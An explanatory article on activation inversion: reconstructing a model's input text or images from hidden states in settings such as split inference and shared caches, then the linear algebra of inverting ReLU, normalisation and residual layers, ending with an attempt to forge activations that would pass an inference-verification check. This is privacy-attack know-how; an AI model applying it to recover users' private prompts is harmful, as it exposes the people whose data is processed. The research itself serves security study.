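# Reconstructing a Model's Inputs from Its Hidden Activations

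## What are hidden activations, and who can see them?

Activation inversion is the reconstruction of a neural network's input from its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Chatbot users never see activations, but engineers send them between machines, store them for reuse and pass them to outside parties, often assuming that nobody could work out the original text or picture from them. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) trace several privacy arguments to this assumption and argue that it fails for the kind of language model now in general use. How badly the assumption fails depends on the network and on what someone has obtained.

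### A prompt inside a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the activations that feed into it by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the activation of neuron *j* as

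$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

where *i* runs over the neurons that feed into *j*. Training fixes the weights, so from one input to the next only the activations change. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A tokenizer splits the phrase "It is in the spirit" into five tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, giving 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. An embedding table then replaces each number with a vector, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096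 in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

The five vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares each query with the keys at its own position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The second step, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. A residual connection adds the result of each step to the vector that went in, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

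A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at the third position of the example depends on "It is in" but not on "spirit". A token also affects the state at its own position more than later ones, at least early in the network. Luo and colleagues ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, then the same sentence with "cat", and compared the states after the first layer. The states differed far more at the fourth position, where the word changed, than at any later position.

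After the last layer, one more matrix turns the state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-1B, this matrix maps 2,048 numbers to 128,256 scores. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

### An image inside a convolutional network

Older, convolutional image classifiers have no tokens. ResNet-18, a standard example, takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. Its first layer slides 64 filters, each seven pixels square, across the picture two pixels at a time. At each position, every filter computes one weighted sum. This produces a 112 by 112 grid, called a feature map, for each filter.

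Later layers apply more filters to the feature maps. The maps get smaller and their number grows, until the last convolutional layer produces 512 maps, each 7 by 7. The network averages each map to a single number, and a final matrix turns the 512 averages into scores for a thousand kinds of object.

The first layer therefore produces 802,816 numbers, over five times as many as the photograph contains, and the final average leaves about one for every 300 in the photograph. These counts are a poor guide to what can be recovered, though. ReLU sets many of the numbers to zero, which discards information. But real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so an attacker who knows what photographs look like needs less information than the count suggests.

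### What it means to invert a layer

Inverting a layer means finding an input that produces a given output. The set of all inputs that produce that output is its preimage. If every preimage contains at most one input, the layer is injective and inversion has a single correct answer. ReLU on its own is not injective, because an output of zero could have come from −1 or −50, and no computation on the output can determine which.

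Whether a language model's input can be recovered from its hidden activations can depend on whether "input" means a vector or a prompt. Vectors vary continuously, while a prompt of a given length is one of a finite set. GPT-2, for example, has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. A layer could therefore map many different vectors to the same output and still give every prompt a different output.

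Someone who has the weights and the per-position states (the hidden states of all five positions at one layer) can recover the prompt one token at a time. The first state depends only on the first token, so they can try 50,257 candidates, keep the one that fits and move on to the second position. The whole prompt takes at most 251,285 trials, while trying 3 × 10²³ prompts is infeasible. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) gives this position-by-position search as the reason why recovery from states at every position is easier than recovery from outputs, the problem it studies.

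The last-token state alone doesn't allow this step-by-step check, because a single vector has to account for the whole prompt, and a half-correct guess may not be recognizable as half correct. Słowikowski and Majewski similarly distinguish a sequence of per-token states from the single pooled vector that an embedding model computes for a sentence. They note that researchers working with pooled vectors typically train a separate inversion model and judge its reconstructions by meaning, whereas with per-token states it is reasonable to expect to recover every token.

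A physical attack shows what someone with only the last-token state might recover. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama-3.2-1B and recorded its electromagnetic emissions during the final matrix multiplication. They used these emissions to estimate the last-token state, and a trained inversion model then recovered the meaning of the user's prompt, though not its exact words. Some of that loss must come from the measurement, since the attackers had only an estimate of the state.

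### Who holds what

Security researchers sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker lacks them but has activations or can submit queries.

The most studied setting is split inference, also called collaborative inference, in which different machines run different layers of one model. Phones are too small to run a large model, but sending a medical question to a cloud server in plain text exposes it. In the compromise that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Does the Server See?*, the user's device holds the embedding table and the first few layers. It computes the hidden states of the whole prompt and sends them to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the result. The server receives nothing else about the prompt, but its operator has the hidden states at every position and, in Fan and colleagues'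 account, the weights of the entire model, including the part on the device. They assume an "honest-but-curious" operator, who follows the protocol but also tries to reconstruct the prompt.

The cut can come much later. *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that accept both images and text, and places the cut after layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, about two thirds of the way through. The server then receives states for the image patches as well as for the words.

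In systems such as Petals, volunteers pool their graphics cards, and each runs a few of a model's layers for strangers. Researchers disagree about how much a volunteer knows. Luo and colleagues assume black-box access, in which the volunteer knows only the parts it hosts but can send its own prompts through the system and record the resulting states. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, assume white-box access, because a Petals server needs the full weights to choose which layers to run. White-box access looks closer to practice. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, point out that a company that ran a secret model on other people's machines would be giving its weights away, so these systems mostly run models whose weights are already public.

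Attention reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, and providers cache them to avoid recomputing them for every request that begins with the same text. An operator that stores these caches has the model's weights and the keys and values for every position of the saved text, at every layer that uses attention. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its prompt cache holds these tensors and not the prompt text, that it may keep them encrypted in storage local to the GPU, and that the maximum retention is 24 hours. The operator also received the prompt itself, so the cache matters as a target if someone else obtains it or if it is kept longer than the text.

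A developer may let an outside auditor inspect hidden states from deep layers, because they help to detect factual errors and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Dong and colleagues imagine an auditor that has the states of a whole prompt at one known layer but doesn't have the model's weights. The auditor can run its own prompts through the model to collect examples. Many commercial models are modified versions of public ones, and an auditor that recognises the original can do better by using the original's weights as a substitute.

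People who check that a computation was done honestly also receive activations, but they usually know the input already. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the checker is the client, who wrote the query and can look up the true weights. The client opens a few activations along random paths from the output back to the input and tests whether each follows from the ones before. Other schemes have a third party rerun the model on the same prompt and compare the results. *TOPLOC* (2025) calculates that storing the last layer's states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take 6.7 terabytes, and proposes a compressed record instead. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes that record as covering the top 128 final-layer activations for every 32 tokens and taking up 258 bytes. Inversion matters here mainly because a cheater could use it to work backwards from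 a false answer to activations that would justify it.

### Neighbouring problems

Recovering training data is a separate problem. The attacker writes prompts that make a model reproduce text it memorised in training, and the victims are the people whose text was in the training set. Attacks on gradients also try to recover training data, but they use the weight updates that participants in joint training send each other.

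Output inversion is much closer. It starts from the model's output, either the generated text or the scores for the next token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced the task in *Language Model Inversion* (2024) and recovered 23% of prompts exactly from the next-token probabilities of Llama-7B. The full set of scores is the last-token state of the final layer multiplied by a known matrix, so a person with all the scores has nearly as much information as a person with that state. Generated text contains far less information. Skapars and colleagues tested their search method on random prompts of up to three tokens in a small model with 33 million parameters. It recovered 99.9% of the prompts from all the scores for one output token, but 0.7% from the token alone.

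Prompt length is the main obstacle. The same method recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens from the scores, but only 13.6% of those with exactly ten tokens, and none on the three-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-3B. Ordinary English is easier to recover than random tokens, and the longest natural prompt the method recovered had 17 tokens.

### Measuring success

Exact match is the share of prompts recovered with every token correct and in place. Token accuracy is the share of positions with the correct token. Token F1 ignores order and combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original, and recall (R) is the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction. If "Pay Anna, not Boris" is reconstructed as "Pay Boris, not Anna", F1 is perfect because the words are the same, but exact match is zero.

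Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close the reconstruction is to the original in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. Even poor reconstructions score well above zero. In one comparison by Skapars and colleagues, a method that got no token right scored 61.5.

Dong and colleagues report all three main measures for 479 short prompts reconstructed from the hidden states of a 32-layer Llama 2 model. One of their attacks adjusts trial embeddings directly until the hidden states match, and the other builds the embeddings from a fixed set of basis vectors.

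| Attack | Layer | Embedding similarity | Token F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 52.6 |
| Direct | 8 | 95.7 | 87.9 | 6.1 |
| Basis vectors | 8 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 48.2 |

From layer 2 to layer 8, the direct attack's similarity score rises slightly, but its exact matches nearly disappear because stray tokens get into the reconstructed text. In one case, the date "2/2/2017" came back as "två017". A reader could still understand most of these prompts, which is enough for many kinds of snooping, but someone looking for a date or a password would do better with the attack that scores lower on similarity.

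For images, mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better; with pixel values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 is 20 decibels. Both give a poor score to a sharp picture shifted by a few pixels, even though a person would hardly notice the shift. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Perceptual error, usually measured with LPIPS, is the distance between the two images' activations in a trained vision network.

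Pixel error and structural similarity can also disagree. Jin and colleagues ran two older attacks, CLIPInversion and SMI, on photographs of faces, using hidden states from Qwen3-VL. CLIPInversion did better on pixel error, with 0.178 against 0.250 for SMI, but worse on structural similarity, with 0.014 against 0.020. Both similarity scores are close to zero, so neither attack recovered much of a face. The best attack in the same comparison reached a pixel error of 0.013 and a structural similarity of 0.63.

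## When can a single layer be undone with linear algebra?

A neural network layer computes

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $W$ the weight matrix, $b$ a vector of constants called the bias, and $f$ a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Someone with white-box access knows everything here except $x$. To find it, they first undo $f$, which gives the pre-activations $z = Wx + b$. Then they subtract $b$ and solve the linear equations $Wx = z - b$. Both steps can fail: $f$ may send different pre-activations to the same output, and the equations may have many solutions. A convolution is also a multiplication by a matrix, though a very large and repetitive one, so the same rules cover image networks.

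### Solving for the input

Suppose a layer has no bias and its matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). For the input $x = (1, 3)$, the pre-activations are 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 and 1·1 − 1·3 = −2. If we ignore $f$ for now, someone who sees (5, −2) has the equations $2x_1 + x_2 = 5$ and $x_1 - x_2 = -2$, and can add them to get $3x_1 = 3$ and conclude that $x = (1, 3)$.

A square weight matrix can be inverted if it has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2) can't be inverted, because the second output is always twice the first and so adds no information about the input. In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) assume that every square weight matrix has full rank, since a random one does with probability one. But a full-rank matrix can be close to losing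 rank, which causes much the same problem in practice.

A wide matrix has fewer outputs than inputs. If the matrix has only the row (2, 1) and the output is 5, the inputs (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 5) all fit. They differ by multiples of (1, −2), which the row multiplies to zero. These multiples form the null space. With $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the null space has at least $n - m$ dimensions. Nancy and colleagues solve such a layer by treating $n - m$ of the inputs as free variables, which gives a formula for the whole preimage instead of one guess. Many models compute the keys and values in their attention caches with wide matrices, so the null space matters there too.

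In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) used the null space to make images. One of their networks has a single layer that turns the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into ten scores, so the layer's null space has at least 774 dimensions. They worked back from the scores for a chosen digit and added random vectors from the null space. The network gave the resulting images a probability of at least 0.9 of being that digit, although they only somewhat resembled real digits.

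The pseudoinverse picks one solution out of the many. It comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Here $V^\top$ rotates or reflects the input, $\Sigma$ multiplies each coordinate by a number called a singular value, and $U$ rotates or reflects the result. The null space consists of the directions that $\Sigma$ multiplies by zero or drops. The pseudoinverse undoes the rotations and reflections, divides by each nonzero singular value, and sets the null-space components to zero. For the row (2, 1) and the output 5, it returns (2, 1), the shortest input that produces that output. The true input was (1, 3), and the difference between the two vectors lies in the null space.

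A tall matrix has more outputs than inputs, and the extra outputs help reduce the effect of errors. Adding the row (1, 1) to the original two makes the layer give 5, −2 and 4. If an error changes the 4 to 4.3, no input fits all three numbers. The pseudoinverse then returns the input whose outputs have the smallest sum of squared differences from those numbers, about (1.02, 3.09). Using only the outputs 5 and 4.3 would give (0.7, 3.6), which is further from the true input.

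### How errors grow

Full rank guarantees recovery only if the outputs are exact. For example, $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.001)$ leaves the first entry alone and divides the second by a thousand, so it turns (1, 3) into (1, 0.003). If an error of 0.001 raises the second output to 0.004, inversion returns (1, 4). The same error in the first output would change the result only slightly, to (1.001, 3).

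The singular values of this matrix are 1 and 0.001, so its condition number is 1,000. The relative error in the recovered input is at most the condition number times the relative error in the output. Here a 0.1% error in the output produces an error of about 32% in the input, which is within the bound of 100%. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) has singular values of about 2.30 and 1.30, so its condition number is only about 1.8. Such errors can accumulate over several layers.

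Regularised inversion amplifies output errors less than plain inversion does, but it introduces a systematic error. Pattichis and colleagues set the smallest singular values to zero until the condition number falls below a limit, for example 100. For $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.001)$ this ignores the second output, so the answer is always (1, 0). That answer is off by 3, whereas plain inversion is off by a thousand times the error in the second output. Ignoring the second output is therefore better only if the error in that output exceeds 0.003.

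A gentler method minimises $\|Wx - z\|^2 + \lambda \|x\|^2$, where $z$ is the observed output and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on long vectors. For each singular value $\sigma$, it multiplies by $\sigma/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$ instead of the $1/\sigma$ used in plain inversion. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the factor for the second entry drops from 1,000 to 500, which halves both the error and the true value.

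Other methods look for sparse inputs, which have few nonzero entries. Photographs and sounds are nearly sparse in a suitable coordinate system, so *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for sparse solutions when it reconstructs training examples from activations. All these choices are guesses about the input. For the row (2, 1) and the output 5, the shortest solution is (2, 1) and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (2.5, 0), so both methods would miss an input of (1, 3).

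### What ReLU removes

With ReLU, the two-row layer outputs (5, 0) instead of (5, −2). The zero means only that $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, so the second equation becomes an inequality. Every input on the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 5$ with $x_1 \le x_2$ fits this output. These inputs form a ray that starts at (5/3, 5/3) and passes through (1, 3) and (0, 5). The pseudoinverse of the remaining row gives (2, 1), which isn't on the ray and would make the layer output (5, 1).

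Adding the row (1, 1) makes the output (5, 0, 4). The two positive entries give $2x_1 + x_2 = 5$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 4$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2 = 3$. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) generalize this method in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*. The active rows are those with positive outputs. The general method subtracts these rows' biases from their outputs, then applies the pseudoinverse of the active rows alone. Different inputs activate different rows, so a single matrix cannot invert the whole layer.

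Even with the three-row layer, some inputs can't be recovered. For (−1, 0) the pre-activations are −2, −1 and −1, so the output is all zeros, and (−2, 0) produces the same output. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer without biases is injective exactly when, for every possible $x$, the active rows span the input space, meaning that no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

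If some direction is perpendicular to every active row, a small enough step in that direction leaves the active outputs unchanged and keeps the inactive rows below zero, so two inputs share an output. The active rows must therefore span the input space. Conversely, suppose the active rows always span and two inputs $a$ and $b$ give the same output. Any row that is positive at their midpoint is positive at $a$ or at $b$. Since the outputs agree, it has the same positive value at both, so it is perpendicular to $a - b$. These rows span the space, so $a - b$ must be zero.

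This condition is easy to check for one input, because the output shows which rows are active. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that checking it for all inputs is coNP-complete, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP. The running time of the paper's algorithm grows like $(d+1)^d$ for an input with $d$ entries, which is far too slow for the 768 entries of a GPT-2 hidden state. But an attacker only needs the rank of the rows that are active for the output they have.

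### How wide a ReLU layer must be

A ReLU layer with $n$ inputs and no biases needs at least $2n$ outputs to be injective. For any $x$ that makes no pre-activation exactly zero, the rows active for $-x$ are the ones inactive for $x$. Each group must span all $n$ input dimensions, which takes at least $n$ rows. Puthawala and colleagues showed that $2n$ rows are enough if half of them are independent and the other half are the same rows with their signs reversed, up to scaling. In the example, the rows (2, 1), (1, −1), (−2, −1) and (−1, 1) turn (1, 3) into (5, 0, 0, 2). Subtracting the second pair of outputs from the first gives (5, −2), the pre-activations of the first two rows.

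A layer with random weights needs more rows. For any one input, a random row is active with probability one half, so slightly more than $2n$ rows nearly always suffice for that input. But the layer has to work for every input, including those that activate very few rows. Puthawala and colleagues showed this with a random layer that had 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs. They started from images of handwritten digits and moved gradually towards an input built to point away from most of the rows. Along the way, they found images that share their output with infinitely many neighbours. They reconstructed these images less accurately from noisy outputs.

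Puthawala and colleagues proved that large layers with independent Gaussian weights and no bias are almost never injective with 3.3 or fewer outputs per input, and almost always injective with 10.5 or more. A later, non-rigorous geometric calculation put the threshold at about 8.34. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) refuted that estimate in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* by proving that any ratio above about 7.65 is enough. They also predicted a threshold near 6.698 using methods from the physics of disordered magnets.

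*The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula behind the physicists' prediction is correct. The threshold is at least 4 and less than 7, and evaluating the formula numerically again gives about 6.698. The lower bound holds because some input makes nearly all of the first $2n$ rows negative at once. That input doesn't depend on the remaining rows, so about half of them are active. If there are fewer than $4n$ rows in total, fewer than $n$ are active.

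Real layers are often narrower than this threshold. The feed-forward network in a transformer commonly widens its input by a factor of four, and the first layer of ResNet-18 has 5.3 outputs per input value. Random ReLU layers with those ratios would map some different inputs to the same output, although the threshold doesn't apply directly to ResNet-18, whose filters repeat the same weights at every position. But with $4n$ random rows, a typical input activates about $2n$, twice as many as recovery needs. Nearly every input that occurs can therefore still be recovered, even though the layer isn't injective. Training may change this, since trained weights can leave far fewer than half of the rows active.

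Biases and the range of inputs also matter. If the two-row layer had a bias of 3 on its second row, the pre-activations would be (5, 1), ReLU would change nothing, and subtracting the bias would recover (5, −2). Haider and colleagues tested random layers with 2 to 30 inputs and up to 150 outputs, checking only whether each was injective on a bounded ball of inputs. Without biases, the transition to injectivity came at about 6.7 outputs per input, even in these small layers. Random biases made the transition less sharp, and larger biases had a stronger effect.

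An injective ReLU layer can still magnify errors. In *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, Freeman and Haider (2025) proved that the worst-case magnification lies between $1/s$ and $2/s$, where $s$ is the smallest singular value of the worst set of active rows. The earlier guarantee by Puthawala and colleagues got weaker as the number of outputs grew. In the example, inverting (2, 1) and (1, −1) multiplies an error by at most 0.77. After ReLU removes the second row, recovery relies on (2, 1) and (1, 1), which point in similar directions, and this maximum rises to 2.6.

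### Activation functions with an inverse

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Maillard and colleagues point out that the layer is then injective exactly when $W$ has full column rank, and that the interesting question becomes how much inversion magnifies errors. With a constant of 0.01, the pre-activations (5, −2) become (5, −0.02). Inversion divides the second output by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in that output becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered pre-activation.

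The sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps every number into the range between 0 and 1. Mathematically, it has an exact inverse, but computers store its output with limited precision. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. The sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995, which rounds to 1, and the inverse of 1 is infinite. The sigmoid of every pre-activation above about 8.3 also rounds to 1. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the limit is about 6.2.

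Half precision stores numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, so a pre-activation of −10 can be recovered from the sigmoid's output to about three decimals. In the running example, a sigmoid layer would store the outputs for 5 and −2 as about 0.9932 and 0.1192. Inverting them gives 4.979 and −2.000, and solving for the input gives (0.993, 2.993) instead of (1, 3). Doubling the input to (2, 6) makes the first pre-activation 10, but the stored output is then only enough to show that it was above 8.3.

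Like ReLU, this kind of saturation turns an equation into an inequality. Freeman and Haider study a simplified version that clips values at a fixed limit. Inputs of bounded size can then be recovered if and only if, for every such input, the rows whose outputs are below the limit span the input space.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. For negative inputs, its output dips slightly below zero, then approaches zero again as the input becomes more negative. Both −2 and about −0.1, for example, give −0.0455. Each negative output therefore has two possible pre-activations, whereas a zero from ReLU has infinitely many. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, a wrong combination of candidates will usually contradict the remaining equations, but the number of combinations doubles with every negative output.

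### What normalisation discards

Transformers rescale a hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give identical results when $\varepsilon$ is zero. So does (11, 12, 13), because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.

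*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically. Before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, LayerNorm removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1) and rescales the rest to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. In two dimensions this loses almost all the information in the input, since every vector whose second entry is larger, such as (1, 3), becomes (−1, 1). In 768 dimensions it removes only two numbers, the mean and the length, and leaves 766 degrees of freedom.

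RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, doesn't subtract the mean and divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced it, describes the result as a vector on a sphere of fixed size. The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become about (0.45, 1.34). RMSNorm therefore loses the length of the vector but keeps its direction, including any part along (1, 1, …, 1).

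In exact arithmetic, a positive $\varepsilon$ preserves the vector's length. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) proves that the rescaling step then never sends two different centred vectors to the same result, so only the mean is lost as long as no entry of $\gamma$ is zero. But the output depends only very weakly on the length. A formula in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) implies that small relative changes in length are multiplied by $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, making the vector 1% longer changes the output by about one part in ten million, which is far too small to detect in 16-bit arithmetic.

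Losing the mean usually matters little. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and found that, on average, the hidden states had almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1) even before normalisation. This was true even of the models with RMSNorm, which never remove that component. However, the lengths of the hidden states varied widely, and normalisation reduced their spread by a factor of 10 to 100.

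An attacker who learns the missing mean and standard deviation can undo LayerNorm exactly if no entry of $\gamma$ is zero. Without them, the problem is still nearly linear. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) writes LayerNorm as multiplication by a fixed matrix and by one number that depends on the input, followed by the addition of a constant vector. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, is easier to undo. Puthawala and colleagues note that after training it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, so it only scales and shifts each number and is invertible unless a scale is zero.

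### Residual connections

In most current language models, normalisation acts only on a copy of the hidden state $x$. The residual connection carries the original, and the step computes $y = x + g(x)$, where $g$ includes the normalisation and everything after it. The $x$ term therefore still contains the length that normalisation discards from the copy.

To recover $x$, start with the guess $x_0 = y$ and repeat

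$$x_{k+1} = y - g(x_k)$$

This is fixed-point iteration. Its convergence depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $g$, the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $L$ is less than one, each round multiplies the error by at most $L$, and the guesses converge to the only possible input. An error in $y$ then causes an error in the recovered input that is at most $1/(1 - L)$ times as large.

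Let $g$ be the two-row ReLU layer from before, with its output multiplied by 0.2, which makes $L$ about 0.46. For the input (1, 3), the layer adds (1, 0), so $y = (2, 3)$. The iteration produces (0.6, 3), (1.16, 3), (0.936, 3) and (1.026, 3), and converges to (1, 3). The ReLU layer's output alone left a ray of possible inputs, but the residual connection preserves the information that the layer discards.

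Without the factor of 0.2, $L$ is 2.3 and the output for (1, 3) is (6, 3). The iteration then alternates between (6, 3) and (−9, 0) forever. No other method could determine the input from this output alone, because (3, −3) also gives (6, 3). A layer with a large $L$ can still be invertible. If $g(x) = 2x$, then $y = 3x$, and dividing by three recovers $x$ even though the iteration diverges.

For a transformer, $L$ depends partly on the size of the hidden states. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* shows that the sensitivity of a block that normalises its input is roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the input's entries, and that the position with the smallest standard deviation sets the limit. Gupta and colleagues found that the norm of hidden states grows across layers. This should help the iteration in later layers, although large weights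 in $g$ can cancel this benefit.

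## What happens when a whole network is inverted layer by layer?

A network applies its layers in order, so the obvious way to invert it is to undo the last layer first, treat the result as the output of the layer before, and continue back to the input. Each step uses the same linear algebra as inverting a single layer, but every step after the first starts from an estimate of the activations, which may be wrong.

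### Working backwards

Pattichis and colleagues set out this procedure for image classifiers that end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the scores only up to a constant. The method takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average logarithm. Then, for each layer from last to first, it undoes the activation function, subtracts the bias, applies the pseudoinverse and adds a random vector from the null space. Finally, it runs the resulting image through the network to check the output.

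Pattichis and colleagues tried layer-by-layer inversion on networks with one, two and six layers. With two or more layers, the resulting images looked like random noise, yet the networks confidently classified them as the chosen digit. An attacker therefore can't treat a matching output as evidence that they have found the original input.

These networks used SELU, an activation function that has an inverse but never outputs anything below about −1.76. The pseudoinverse can return a lower value for a hidden activation, such as −3. No pre-activation produces that value, so the procedure has to stop or try another null-space vector.

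Layer-by-layer inversion is harder with ReLU. Suppose the three-row ReLU layer from the previous section, which turns (1, 3) into (5, 0, 4), is followed by a second layer with the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The network's output is (5, 4). The pseudoinverse of the second layer gives the hidden activations as (2, 3, 1), the shortest vector that produces this output. All three numbers are positive, so the attacker treats all three ReLU rows as active, and least squares gives an input of about (1.71, −1.14). The network turns this input into (5.14, 3.43), which doesn't match the original output. If the attacker had the true hidden activations, (5, 0, 4), they could recover (1, 3) exactly.

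A careful attacker keeps every possible set of hidden activations. Here they have the form (2 + *t*, 3 − *t*, 1 + *t*), with *t* between −1 and 3 because ReLU outputs can't be negative. Only the two endpoints correspond to an input, which is (1, 3) at *t* = 3 and (5/3, −7/3) at *t* = −1. For any *t* in between, the three equations for the input contradict each other.

For a single ReLU layer, any point on the line between two solutions is also a solution. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that this can fail with two layers, where the preimage can be two separate points.

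Errors in the output can also grow on the way back. Lei and colleagues inverted noisy ReLU layers with linear programming, which finds an input that satisfies a set of linear equations and inequalities. They proved that an output error of at most ε leads to an input error of at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{c}\right)^{d}\varepsilon$$

where *d* is the number of layers and *c* measures how much the active rows can shrink a vector. With *c* = 1, ten layers could multiply the error by 1,024. The guarantee also requires enough activations in each layer to stand out from the noise, because an attacker who mistakes an inactive neuron for an active one adds a false equation.

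### An attempt to forge activations

Anchuri and colleagues used the backward procedure to attack their own protocol for checking a server's work. They assumed a dishonest server that answers with a cheaper model but knows the weights of the model it was supposed to run.

They tested this on a small network that classifies irises into three species from four measurements. It has two hidden ReLU layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, and three outputs. For each of 120 samples, they started from the output and applied an inverse of each weight matrix in turn. They did this with the pseudoinverse, with an inverse computed from the singular value decomposition, and with a regularised inverse that had a penalty of 0.0001. They then compared the reconstructed activations with the true ones. The first two methods gave identical pass rates:

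| Layer | Within 0.0001 | Within 0.001 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 0.8% | 9.2% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Second hidden | 0% | 1.7% | 17.5% | 73.3% |
| Output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All layers at once | 0% | 0% | 11.7% | 73.3% |

The perfect score for the output layer means little, because the attack starts from the three outputs, and three equations in 32 unknowns have an exact solution whenever the weight matrix has full rank. But these equations leave 29 dimensions of the second hidden layer undetermined, and the next step back leaves another 32 undetermined in the first hidden layer.

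Pass rates were lowest in the second hidden layer and higher in the first, which doesn't quite match Anchuri and colleagues' statement that the reconstruction got steadily worse further from the output. They recorded the minimum, mean and maximum difference in each layer but don't state which one the pass rates use, so the 73.3% may not mean that every activation was within 0.1 of its true value.

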